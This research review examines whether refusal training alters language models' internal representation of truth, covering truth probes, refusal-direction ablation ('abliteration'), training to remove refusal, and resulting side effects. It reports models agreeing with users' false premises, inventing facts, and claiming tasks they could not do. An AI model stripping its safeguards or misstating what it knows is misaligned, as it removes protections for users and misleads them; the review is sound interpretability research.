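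When a prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model answered incorrectly on one to four of the 25 facts, depending on the wording. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", its answer accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25. The model clearly had most of these facts, since it gave them correctly when asked.

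Davide and Collovà also estimated which words the intermediate activations were pushing the model towards. In 25 of the 29 errors across all the prompts, the correct word was among the top ten. This could be mere association, because a prompt that mentions the capital of France is likely to make "Paris" rank highly. But removing the direction for the false word from the activations made the model give the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases, while removing a random direction never did.

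So what a model states can differ from what it represents as true even on questions it has no reason to refuse. Davide and Collovà suspect that preference training taught Minerva to go along with its users. They have not run the test on the base model, which might also go along with users because it continues text in a way that fits what came before.

They also fitted a truth probe on 640 other prompts. It was 77% accurate at its best layer, about a third of the way through the model, but removing its direction restored none of the 25 correct answers and changed only three outputs. They take this as proof that a model can contain information that a probe can read but that doesn't affect what the model says. The experiment doesn't prove this, because they removed the direction in later layers, where the probe was only about 61% accurate, and because erasing the difference between true and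 false shouldn't be expected to supply a missing fact. Adding the direction, as Marks and Tegmark did, would have been a fairer test of whether the model uses it.

### What a before-and-after comparison needs

A comparison needs a copy of the model from just before refusal training and probes that work on both versions. Training can rotate the truth direction, and an old probe would then fail on the new model even though the information was intact. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared probe directions from before and after a form of fine-tuning that made a Llama model broadly misaligned, and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.58. They therefore fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model.

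The best approach is to use two probes, one fitted before refusal training and one after, both on neutral facts. If the old probe fails on refused topics after training and the new one succeeds, the representation has moved but the information is still there. If both fail where the old one used to succeed, the distinction between true and false has weakened or no longer lies along the general truth direction. A third probe fitted on the refused topics could distinguish these two cases, though it might pick up features of the topic that the model never uses to judge truth.

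Scores from different probes have no common scale, so Sturgeon and colleagues set the average score of false statements in each model to 0 and that of true statements to 1. On this scale, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to play historical figures shifted scores by just 0.05 for falsehoods that those figures believed. To control for topic, the researchers compared false claims that Darwin would have accepted, such as the existence of a light-carrying ether, with false claims on similar topics that he would have rejected. They also checked whether the models defended the false claims when challenged and reasoned from them in later answers.

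A study of refusal needs an equivalent control, namely topics of similar difficulty that the model still answers. Suppose the gap between true and false statements falls from 0.9 to 0.5 on refused topics and from 0.9 to 0.8 on comparable permitted ones. The general effect of the training then accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4 fall on refused topics, and the remaining 0.3 is associated with refusal.

Harmfulness can also confound a truth probe, though this is rarely a problem in ordinary truth probing. Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal most clearly at the end of a request, and truth probes also read activations at the end of the text. On dangerous subjects, truth and harm can easily coincide, since correct instructions for making a poison are more harmful than incorrect ones. A probe might then appear to detect truth when it is detecting harm. For a health myth such as the bleach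 cure, the false claim is more harmful than the true one. A good test set would include both kinds of case, so that a probe for harm would score no better than chance.

The comparison most needs true and false statements about topics the model has learned to refuse. Du and colleagues have done most of the rest. They fitted probes on base and post-trained models, tested the base model's probes on the post-trained ones, and steered the models with the probes' directions. But their statements concern cities, translations, inventors, animals, chemical symbols and general science, none of which a chat model normally refuses to discuss. Researchers could turn Epifantsev and colleagues' forced-choice questions on hazardous knowledge into matched true and false statements, with and without "not". The models that Nikolić and colleagues trained to refuse mathematics would be even easier to test, because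 anyone can check a sum and its truth is unrelated to how dangerous it is.

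## Does the representation of truth survive post-training?

Du and colleagues came closest to the comparison that the question needs. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each as a base model and as an instruct model. To each pair they added a version that had received only supervised fine-tuning, on a collection of example conversations called Tulu. (The fine-tuned Llama model comes from a different team than the instruct model, so it is not an earlier stage of the same training.)

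### Finding where a model retrieves a fact

Their first method was activation patching, the swapping of single activations that Marks and Tegmark used to decide where to read their probes. Du and colleagues paired true and false statements that differed only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the false statement with one activation at a time taken from the true one, and calculated

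*M* = ln( P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") )

Suppose the model normally gives the Seattle statement a 2% chance of "TRUE" and a 98% chance of "FALSE", so *M* is −3.9. If swapping one activation at the city's name changes these to 90% and 10%, *M* rises to 2.2. That activation must therefore carry information that decides the answer. Repeating the swap at every layer and token position, and averaging over many pairs, maps where the model retrieves such facts.

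The maps for the Llama base and instruct models were nearly the same, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements. In both models, swaps mattered mainly at the subject, the object and the last token. One set used facts from the Tulu conversations to check that the result also holds for facts in the fine-tuning data. On that set, the correlation between the base and fine-tuned Llama models was 0.997. The Mistral models gave similar results, except that the fine-tuned version failed on negated statements about Spanish words. It gave the false ones a 78% chance of "TRUE" even before any swap, so swaps could show little on that set.

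These correlations reflect the location of the facts more than their strength. Du and colleagues divided each map's range into 20 equal bands and set values in the lower ten to zero, so two maps correlate well if their few strong spots coincide. The rescaling also removes overall strength, so the map would look the same even if post-training had cut the effect of every swap to a tenth.

Du and colleagues also patched activations between the base and post-trained models. Activations from the base model almost always moved the post-trained model's answer towards "TRUE", but activations from the post-trained model often failed to do the same in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and also develops new ones.

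Transferring activations from the base model to the instruct model worked, which is good evidence that the old representations still work after post-training. The failures in the other direction are harder to interpret, because the base model was never trained to use the instruct model's activations, which might hold the same fact in a slightly different form. For instance, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that activations in Gemma 2's two-billion-parameter chat model were generally larger than in the base model.

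Minder and colleagues also looked for representations that only the chat model has. They fitted a shared dictionary of features to the activations of both Gemma models, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. If a feature's vector for the base model has almost no length, the feature helps describe only the chat model. One such feature was active when the user stated something false, and several others responded to different reasons for refusing. But the method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different text. The false-information feature might therefore be an existing assessment of truth that post-training has connected to correcting users.

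### The base model's probe works on the instruct model

For the truth probes, Du and colleagues used the difference of means between true and false statements. They fitted each probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth. The important test was to fit a probe on the base model's activations and then apply it, unchanged, to the instruct model's. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test topic | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on instruct model | Base probe on instruct model |
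|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06% | 94.65% | 95.91% |
| Spanish words | 97.16% | 95.18% | 98.94% |
| Inventors | 92.72% | 88.73% | 92.18% |
| Animals | 97.20% | 98.75% | 96.46% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.02% | 96.18% | 95.13% |
| General science | 77.05% | 82.47% | 80.86% |

In the first row, the base model's probe correctly labelled 95.91% of city statements from the instruct model's activations, compared with 94.65% for the instruct model's own probe. Averaged over the six topics, the base model's probe scored 93.2% and the instruct model's scored 92.7%. In Mistral, the base model's probe was never more than 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the instruct model's, and it was 4.7 points more accurate on Spanish words.

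The last column is, if anything, slightly higher than the middle one. It would be far lower if post-training had generally scrambled the distinction between true and false. Post-training did change the activations, though, and the old probe became more accurate. In the first row, it scored 81% on the base model and 96% on the instruct model. Post-training may have moved true and false city statements further apart along the direction, or shifted them so that the probe's dividing line separates them better.

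A probe could still be reading something that the instruct model no longer uses. Du and colleagues therefore steered the models with the truth directions, measuring

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (1 − D_false)

where D is again the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 1 would mean complete certainty that the false statements are true, which is a stricter scale than Marks and Tegmark used. In the Llama instruct model, its own direction had effects between 0.62 and 0.88 on the six topics, and the base model's direction had effects between 0.66 and 0.90. The two never differed by more than 0.04 on any topic. With either direction, the model labelled the statement that Paris is in China "TRUE" with 94% probability. Results for Mistral differed by at most 0.02.

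This is the best evidence that the truth direction survives. A direction computed before post-training could steer the instruct model so well only if the model's later layers still responded to it in much the same way.

Post-training does change how confident a model's outputs are. In the same study, Du and colleagues looked for the cause in "entropy neurons", which make a model's predictions more or less concentrated without changing which token is most likely. They picked the ten clearest examples in each model. Base and post-trained versions shared at least eight of the ten, so these neurons do not explain the change, and they did not find what does. A model's forced-choice probability for "TRUE" could therefore fall from 95% to 60% after post-training for a reason unrelated to truth.

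### The refusal direction transfers less well

Du and colleagues ran a similar transfer test on refusal, which provides a comparison for the truth result. They computed refusal directions using Arditi and colleagues' method, then tested ablation on 100 new harmful requests and steering on 100 new harmless ones. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I can't".

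| Instruct model | Harmful requests refused, no change | Own direction ablated | Base direction ablated | Harmless requests refused, own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

In Llama, ablating the instruct model's own refusal direction nearly eliminated refusals, while ablating the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect. This is very different from the result for truth, and it suggests that post-training mostly rebuilds the mechanism that controls refusal and leaves the truth direction unchanged, as the gating hypothesis would predict.

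However, the contrast is less clear than it looks in the first row. Ablating the Llama base model's refusal direction in the base model itself lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. A direction that has so little effect in its own model will probably have little effect in another, whatever post-training does. (Adding the direction worked better, raising the base model's refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%.) Du and colleagues also used whichever layer and token position gave the most effective direction in each model. The chosen token was the fourth from the end of the prompt for the Llama base model and the last for the instruct model, so part of the low similarity between the two directions may come from reading different tokens.

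Results also vary among the other models. Gemma is better evidence for a real change, because both of its directions came from the same layer and position, and ablating the base direction lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%. But in the small Qwen model, ablating the base direction removed most refusals. Du and colleagues count this as an unsuccessful transfer because ablating the model's own direction removed even more. In the fine-tuned Llama model, adding the base direction made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, a result they call abnormal and leave for future work.

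The low similarity seems to contradict an earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues. They took refusal directions from chat models and found that the matching base models' activations already pointed along those directions for harmful requests, and much less for harmless ones. They suggest that fine-tuning repurposes an existing representation instead of building a new one.

Both results can be right. Suppose that in a base model, the average harmful request differs from the average harmless one by (1, 5), where the first number tracks harm and the second tracks some difference in phrasing. In the chat model, the difference is (5, 0). The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, yet in the base model harmful requests still lie further along the chat model's direction, on average, than harmless ones. On this reading, pretraining produces a weak signal for harm, and post-training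 strengthens it and connects it to refusal.

### Base models already refuse some requests

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, so measuring one may not show what a model represents before any refusal training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and found that they refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both kinds of model refused about 3% of harmless requests. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) also includes refusals by a much newer base model, Olmo-3-7B-Base.

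In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the refusal directions also controlled refusal in the base models. Steering with the direction from either the base or the chat version raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and ablating the direction nearly eliminated refusals. Kissane and colleagues therefore think chat training in these two models mostly amplifies a mechanism that pretraining already produced.

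Base models may refuse harmful requests because their pretraining text contained chatbot transcripts. Kissane and colleagues tested this with LLaMA 1 7B, which Meta trained on text from before the release of ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, often bluntly. When steered with its own refusal direction, it often claimed not to understand the request or to be incapable of it. Ablating that direction did not stop refusals in either the base model or its chat version. LLaMA 1 7B may therefore lack the single mechanism found in the newer models, although it was also a weaker model that sometimes repeated the instruction instead of answering.

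Readers of the post questioned whether the newer models were really base models. The technical report on Qwen 2, the successor to the Qwen model in the experiment, describes adding instruction data to pretraining, and the Gemma 2 report describes filtering out unsafe text. In a later check, Pythia-12B, an older model with well-documented training data, refused 13% of harmful requests, often in otherwise nonsensical responses. Some refusal evidently comes from ordinary text, in which assistants sometimes say no, but much of the refusal in recent base models may come from pretraining data that resembles post-training data.

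This makes the base model a weaker "before" measurement. If exposure to refusals during pretraining had already changed how a model represents dangerous subjects, the base and post-trained models would both have that change, and comparing them would not reveal it. The comparison can detect only the additional effect of post-training.

### A stable direction can hide changes to particular facts

The truth direction is an average over hundreds of statements, so it can stay fixed while individual statements move along it. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 statements, ten of which concern a subject the model refuses to discuss, and post-training makes the model represent all ten wrongly. A probe that had labelled them correctly would lose one percentage point of accuracy, which is less than several of the differences in the truth-probe table. Slocum and colleagues produced a real case of this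 kind when they used documents about cake-baking to implant falsehoods in a model. Probes fitted on unrelated knowledge mostly classified those falsehoods as true.

A probe can be equally accurate on both models and still label individual statements differently. If it gets 95 of 100 statements right in each, the five errors may be on the same statements or on entirely different ones. Du and colleagues report averages by topic, so their tables don't show which is the case. A list of the statements whose labels changed would be more informative, particularly if the changes clustered around one subject.

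Chat models also discuss all six topics freely. Chemical symbols come closest to a hazardous subject, but a fact like "Arsenic has the symbol As" is public knowledge. The experiments therefore rule out a general loss of the true-false distinction in the models tested, but not a loss limited to refused subjects.

Post-training includes much besides refusal training, so opposite effects could cancel out. If refusal training lowered a probe's accuracy by three points and the rest of post-training raised it by three, the comparison would show no change. The improvement on city statements shows that at least some part of post-training affects probe accuracy.

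A surviving truth direction also does not mean that the model still reports what it represents as true. Liang and colleagues studied a shopping assistant that made far more false claims after its training. They did not probe its truth direction, which could easily have stayed in place.

The result may also depend on the form of the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes fitted on bare statements with probes fitted on the same material after an instruction to judge its correctness. For factual statements, the two directions were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers, roughly where Du and colleagues read theirs. Du and colleagues describe the format they used to fit their direction inconsistently, with four worked examples before each statement in the main text and statements on their own in an appendix. In either case, their result covers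 only one way of presenting a fact. Refusals occur when a user asks for something in a chat, and the probe might transfer less well there.

### Larger models and sensitive statements

Du and colleagues ran their truth experiments on models with seven or eight billion parameters. No replication of their transfer test has turned up for a model of around 70 billion parameters or for statements about refused subjects, though either may exist.

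Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest check at that size in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, using the same six neutral topics. They fitted probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on five topics in the Llama-3.1-70B base model and on all six in its instruct version. In the 8-billion-parameter pair, they beat chance on four topics in each version. The number of topics on which the probes worked didn't fall after post-training in either pair, which is mildly reassuring. But a probe can beat chance without being very accurate, and because each model had its own probes, the experiment can't show that the direction stayed the same.

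There is some reason to expect larger models to do at least as well. Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better between topics in the larger Llama 2 models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, a probe fitted only on comparisons between numbers was more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words. A direction that general seems less likely to stop tracking truth when training changes how the model responds.

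Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) partly replicate this result at the smaller size in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, using attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. They scored each head by how well a probe on its output could distinguish correct answers from invented ones when the model had relevant context. They used the base models' scores to decide which heads to strengthen in the fine-tuned versions. Accuracy at spotting invented answers rose from 34.9% to 37.4% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 38.9% to 48.5% in Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2. So the scores carried over, but even the improved models were less accurate than random guessing between two labels. The test also measures whether an answer fits the supplied context, not what the model represents as true about the world.

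The available work on sensitive statements starts from models that have already had post-training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tried probes on false statements that heavily censored Qwen3 models made about the censored topics. Sturgeon and colleagues found that further fine-tuning made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model broadly misaligned and moved denials of historical atrocities towards the "true" end of its probe's scale. That training was nothing like refusal training, but it affected some subjects much more than others, and a test on cities and chemical symbols would have missed most of the change.

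## What happens to truthfulness when refusal is removed?

Researchers can also work in reverse, removing refusals from a finished chat model and seeing what else changes. If refusal were purely a gate, truthfulness should stay the same. Removing whatever stops the arithmetic model from answering wouldn't turn 102 into 112, and removing refusals should have no effect on questions the model had never refused. Experiments mostly support this prediction, but the edited models consistently do slightly worse on one test of truthfulness.

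### A small loss on questions about misconceptions

Arditi and colleagues permanently ablated the refusal direction from the weights of their 13 chat models and tested each model before and after. The average score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by about 0.5 percentage points. Most changes on other tests of reasoning and maths were too small to distinguish from noise, but Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had some larger losses.

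The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum, that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception. All 13 models scored lower on it after ablation, by an average of 3.2 points. The losses ranged from 1.0 points in Llama 2 70B to 5.9 in Yi 6B.

Each question in this version of the test comes with a list of true and false answers, and the score is the share of the model's probability that goes to the true ones. Suppose a model gives one true answer a probability of 0.003 and one false answer 0.002. Its score on that question is 0.003/0.005, or 60%. If ablation raises the false answer to 0.003, the score falls to 50%. The model doesn't write a reply, so refusals can't count for or against it, and the drop isn't simply the result of refusals that used to pass as truthful replies.

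A loss of one or two points in a single model could easily be chance, but all 13 models lost points. If each model were equally likely to gain or lose, independently of the others, that would happen only once in 8,192 tries. The real probability is higher because the models answered the same questions and some are closely related, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Within each family, the largest model lost the least. In Qwen, the loss shrank from 4.6 points at 1.8 billion parameters to 1.4 at 72 billion.

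Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's questions are close to the kind that models are trained to refuse, since its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B model corrected the premise, and the edited model answered differently. They also note that earlier researchers had seen TruthfulQA scores fall after fine-tuning a model to stop refusing.

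This explains why the answers might change, but not why they should become less true. A model could stop refusing to discuss conspiracies and still deny them, as the edited Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters did in one case. When Arditi and colleagues asked it for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it replied that there was none and began listing evidence that the Earth is round.

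### How much depends on the edit?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on seven chat models. They also used optimisation to search for a more precise direction, one that still controlled refusal but changed replies to harmless requests as little as possible. These are the TruthfulQA scores:

| Chat model | Unedited | Usual direction ablated | More precise direction ablated |
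|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Removing the usual direction lowered these models' truthfulness scores by 5.6 points on average, and removing the more precise one lowered them by 3.1. Roughly two-fifths of the usual drop therefore seems to come from imprecision rather than from the loss of refusal. The rest may also come from imprecision, because nobody knows whether an even more precise direction exists. Larger models may not be less affected. In the table, Qwen 2.5 14B lost 7.5 points when the usual direction was removed, about twice as much as the version with 1.5 billion parameters.

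Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, found losses of 2.7 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Wollschläger and colleagues found a loss of 4.4 points in the same Qwen model, although their score before the edit was almost the same. The two teams chose their directions separately, which presumably explains much of the difference.

### Does the edited model still have the true answer?

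These scores can't show whether an edited model has lost the true answer or only become less likely to choose it. The most direct attempt to find out is an unreviewed forum post from July 2026, which the forum's automatic filter rejected under a rule against text written or edited with a language model. The rule is about how posts are written, so the measurements could still be right, but no independent researcher appears to have checked them.

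The post compares a truth probe with forced-choice answers before and after ablation, mainly in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The forced choice offers only the best true answer and the best false one, because the wording of the longer lists can hint at the answer. The model favoured the true answer on 49.9% of 790 questions before ablation and 46.3% afterwards, about 28 fewer questions. The probe's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.7%, which could be chance. The post concludes that the model still represents the truth but is now more likely to state a popular falsehood, which would be a disposition shift.

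Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar but weaker pattern. In Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-9B, the forced-choice answers did not change significantly. The Gemma result conflicts with the table above, where the same model had the largest loss. The two tests score answers differently, which might explain the conflict, but the post describes its Gemma result as provisional.

The effect was larger when the models wrote their own answers. The share of Qwen's answers that contained at least one falsehood rose from 18.6% to 30.6%, with 115 answers becoming false and 20 becoming true. Llama's share rose from 42.2% to 47.7%, and Gemma's hardly changed (31.5% to 30.8%). Many of the new falsehoods were invented details in otherwise correct answers. For example, the original Qwen model said that the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has no recorded composer, while the edited one confidently named the wrong person.

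Developers who remove refusals usually check their work by measuring KL divergence on ordinary prompts, which can miss this kind of change. The Qwen edit had a divergence of only 0.034, but an even smaller divergence can change the model's answer when two answers have nearly equal probability. For example, if the true answer's probability in a two-way choice falls from 55% to 45%, the false answer becomes more likely, but the divergence is only 0.1 × ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.02.

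The conclusion depends most on the probe result, which is the weakest part of the argument. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) found that TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be longer and more hedged than its false ones, and that a classifier could use this difference in style to tell them apart. If the forum post's probe did the same, its score would stay near 87% even if the model had lost the facts entirely. The post controls for length, word frequency and fluency when it analyses the forced-choice answers, but those controls don't show what the probe detected.

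In the free answers, a model that answers more questions will usually produce more falsehoods, because a refusal or an admission of ignorance contains no false claim. Longer answers are also more likely to be marked false, because a single false detail counts against the whole answer. If every claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with four claims contains a falsehood 18.5% of the time and an answer with seven claims 30.2% of the time. The whole increase in falsehoods could therefore come from the model answering more often and at greater length, without it becoming less reliable on any particular claim. That would still be a change in disposition, but not a new preference for popular falsehoods.

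Kabir and Tiganj provide a partial check on the free answers. They asked models about things that don't exist, where the right response is to say so. After ablation, Qwen2.5-7B made up information in 75.5% of cases, up from 60.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell slightly, from 16.0% to 12.5%. These results support the forum post's result for Qwen, though in a smaller and probably older model, but not its result for Llama. Kabir and Tiganj did not use truth probes, so the claim that the edited models still represented the truth internally rests on the unreviewed post.

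### Decisions that the models never refused

Removing refusal can also change behaviour that has little to do with either refusal or truth. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this with bets on the stock market. ("Abliteration" is a common name for building the ablation into a model's weights.) Fafuła compared a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with versions of each that a third party had abliterated. Every version read the same briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and predicted each week whether each share price would go up or down, which the original models never refused to do. With five attempts at each prediction over 18 weeks, this produced 21,600 decisions.

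Given the same evidence, the edited Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. The difference appeared in both rising and falling markets. Before collecting the data, Fafuła had registered the prediction that the edited models would be more optimistic. Both edited models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions. In Qwen, these fell from 3.46 to 1.29 per 100 words, although Fafuła chose the list of words after the experiment. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma.

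Fafuła concludes that the edit disturbed an unrelated part of how the models make decisions, rather than releasing optimism that refusal training had held back. The original models never refused the task, so refusal was not suppressing an opinion. And if the edit had simply made the models speak more freely, both should have become more confident, but one became more confident and the other less.

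Neither reason is conclusive. An activation can extend some way along the refusal direction without causing a refusal, so the direction could have been making the original models slightly more cautious. Gemma's confidence also fell by less than a hundredth of the scale, which is weak evidence that the two models responded in opposite ways. But even if the direction did restrain the models' optimism, it was not purely a gate, because it influenced answers that the models gave without refusing.

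None of the four versions could predict the market, and Fafuła chose the task partly because it is close to a coin flip. The experiment shows a change in inclination, so it can't reveal a loss of knowledge. The paper is also a draft by one independent researcher, and it examines models from a single editor whose procedure isn't fully public. A more careful edit might have had smaller side effects.

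### Removing refusal by training

Further training can also remove refusal. Kabir and Tiganj compared ablation with two kinds of training, one that had the model imitate harmful replies and one that rewarded it for complying.

| Model | Version | TruthfulQA | School maths | Makes up facts about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 62.9% | 83.8% | 60.8% |
| | Ablation | 60.2% | 84.7% | 75.5% |
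| | Reward for complying | 60.0% | 83.7% | 98.8% |
| | Imitation | 45.9% | 74.6% | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 55.0% | 76.9% | 16.0% |
| | Ablation | 50.8% | 77.0% | 12.5% |
| | Reward for complying | 45.0% | 77.5% | 97.0% |
| | Imitation | 41.4% | 2.4% | 98.3% |

Imitation did so much general damage, especially to Llama, that its effect on TruthfulQA reveals little about refusal. The models rewarded for complying are more informative because they could still do maths. When asked about something that doesn't exist, they nearly always invented an answer. They also claimed to have done tasks they had no means of doing. They seem to have learned to go along with any request, harmful or not, even when they couldn't fulfil it.

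Kabir and Tiganj then trained the rewarded models for 50 more steps on 16 prompts, rewarding them for admitting when they could not do something. Llama's rate of invention dropped from 97% to 2%, well below its rate before either round of training, while the model remained almost as willing to comply with harmful requests. Qwen's rate fell to 78.8%. Sixteen prompts can't teach a model which of thousands of names are real, so either Llama already had some way to tell, or it learned to deny everything unfamiliar. Either way, this looks much more like a change in disposition than a loss and recovery of knowledge. The study did not repeat the training with different random starting points, so the exact figures may not be stable.

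A model that never went through refusal training would be a better comparison than one from which researchers later removed it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes such a model, OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o. Its developers filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the post-training data, then trained it to answer every query. On 44 prompts designed to bring out malicious or unethical behaviour, it gave bad responses 7% of the time. These came from a few narrow areas, such as replies to vulnerable users, rather than from a general tendency to misbehave.

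Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned both versions of GPT-4o on incorrect advice in subjects such as health and car maintenance. Both became broadly misaligned (willing to promote illegal or unethical actions, for instance), and safety training made little difference. When they instead used reinforcement learning on a smaller reasoning model, the helpful-only version became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary one. Refusal training may therefore offer some protection against later training that rewards wrong answers, though this difference appeared in only one of the two settings.

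These tests measured malice, not accuracy. A helpful-only GPT-4o could show no malice and still repeat more misconceptions, since training it to answer every query would presumably make it less likely to admit ignorance. Running TruthfulQA on both versions would test this. According to the forum post, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger have found that fine-tuning models to be helpful-only worsens their behaviour in areas well beyond refusal. If so, ablation isn't the only way of removing refusal that has side effects.

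### Imprecision, overlap or disposition?

Results with a more precise direction show that an imprecise edit causes part of the loss on TruthfulQA. But imprecision alone doesn't explain why the damage is so selective. Random damage should also lower scores in maths and general knowledge, which barely changed in most models. And it should turn wrong answers into right ones about as often as the reverse, at least where the model is nearly undecided. Imprecision could still explain the selective damage if post-training had trained the models to avoid repeating misconceptions common in their pretraining text, and if almost any disturbance weakens the effect of this training first.

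The refusal and truth directions might also overlap, so that removing one takes away part of the other. Let *c* be the cosine similarity between them. If a true statement and its false counterpart differ by an amount *k* along the truth direction, then after ablation of the refusal direction the difference is

*k*(1 − *c*²)

With a similarity of 0.1, the gap between true and false shrinks by 1%, and with 0.3 it shrinks by 9%, so a modest overlap would barely narrow it. The overlap could also shift the readings of all statements up or down together, but a shift that affects the true and false answers equally wouldn't make a model prefer the false one.

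Nobody seems to have measured this overlap directly, and a low value would not completely rule out the explanation. Wollschläger and colleagues found that even perpendicular directions can affect each other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that ordinary cosine similarity is unreliable for comparing directions, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. It cites a correlation of only 0.59 between the cosine similarity of two truth probes and how well they work on each other's tasks.

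For comparison, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) ablated a truth direction as part of an unlearning method. In Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA fell by 14.0 points. That drop is much larger than any from ablating the refusal direction in the studies above, which suggests that refusal ablation leaves most of the truth direction in place. But the comparison is loose because the two procedures differ in many ways.

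A shift in disposition fits the evidence best, although the shift may be in how much the models hedge more than in how truthful they are. TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be hedged, and Fafuła's edited models used fewer words expressing uncertainty. A model that had only become less inclined to hedge would lose points on TruthfulQA, keep its maths scores and state more falsehoods when it wrote freely. The forum post's controls for length and fluency would not necessarily rule this out, because a short, fluent answer can also be cautious.

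The refusal direction could affect hedging if it overlaps with the signal that makes a model admit ignorance. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found some overlap in Qwen3-4B. In the middle layers, the direction for declining harmful requests was relatively similar to the one for declining questions beyond the model's knowledge, and changing one affected the other. That would help explain why ablation made a Qwen model invent more facts about nonexistent things. Ablation did not have this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where Aaliyan found the two directions almost perpendicular and abstention intact after ablation. However, Aaliyan also found them close to perpendicular in a smaller check on Qwen3-8B, so the explanation may not hold even within the Qwen family.

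## Which kinds of training change the assessment as well as the output?

Experiments that remove refusal mostly suggest a change in how readily a model commits to an answer, with little sign that it loses facts. The distortion hypothesis looks stronger for training that teaches a model to make claims about a subject. A bare refusal contains no such claims, but a refusal with reasons does, as do false answers the model is trained to give and opinions it is rewarded for expressing.

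### What the training text requires

Training the arithmetic model to refuse with an apology can reduce the probabilities of "102" and "112" by the same proportion, so it needn't change which answer is more likely. Training it to answer "112" must change that, because the training succeeds only when this wrong answer becomes more likely than "102".

A reward for agreeing with the user favours "112" when the user proposes 112 and "102" when the user proposes 102, so the model can get the reward by copying the user's number without changing how it multiplies. Because the user's number serves as a cue for when to give a false answer, the model can keep the true answer for all other cases. Training that repeats the false answer in every context does not reward keeping the true one.

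This concerns only the changes that the training requires. Training can also cause other changes, because the same weights serve many purposes, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Stock refusals and refusals with reasons

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim took 256 replies to harmful requests and separated the boilerplate apology from the reasons that followed it. They fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on different parts of these replies, mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmless lookalikes are requests that only sound harmful, such as asking how to blow up a balloon.

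| Replies in the safety training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Apology only | 2% | 48% |
| Apology, then reasons | 2% | 39% |
| Reasons only | 6% | 71% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 5% | 80% |

Dropping the apology made the model much better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, but slightly less safe on this set of requests. On a second set, all four versions answered between 2% and 4% of harmful requests. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

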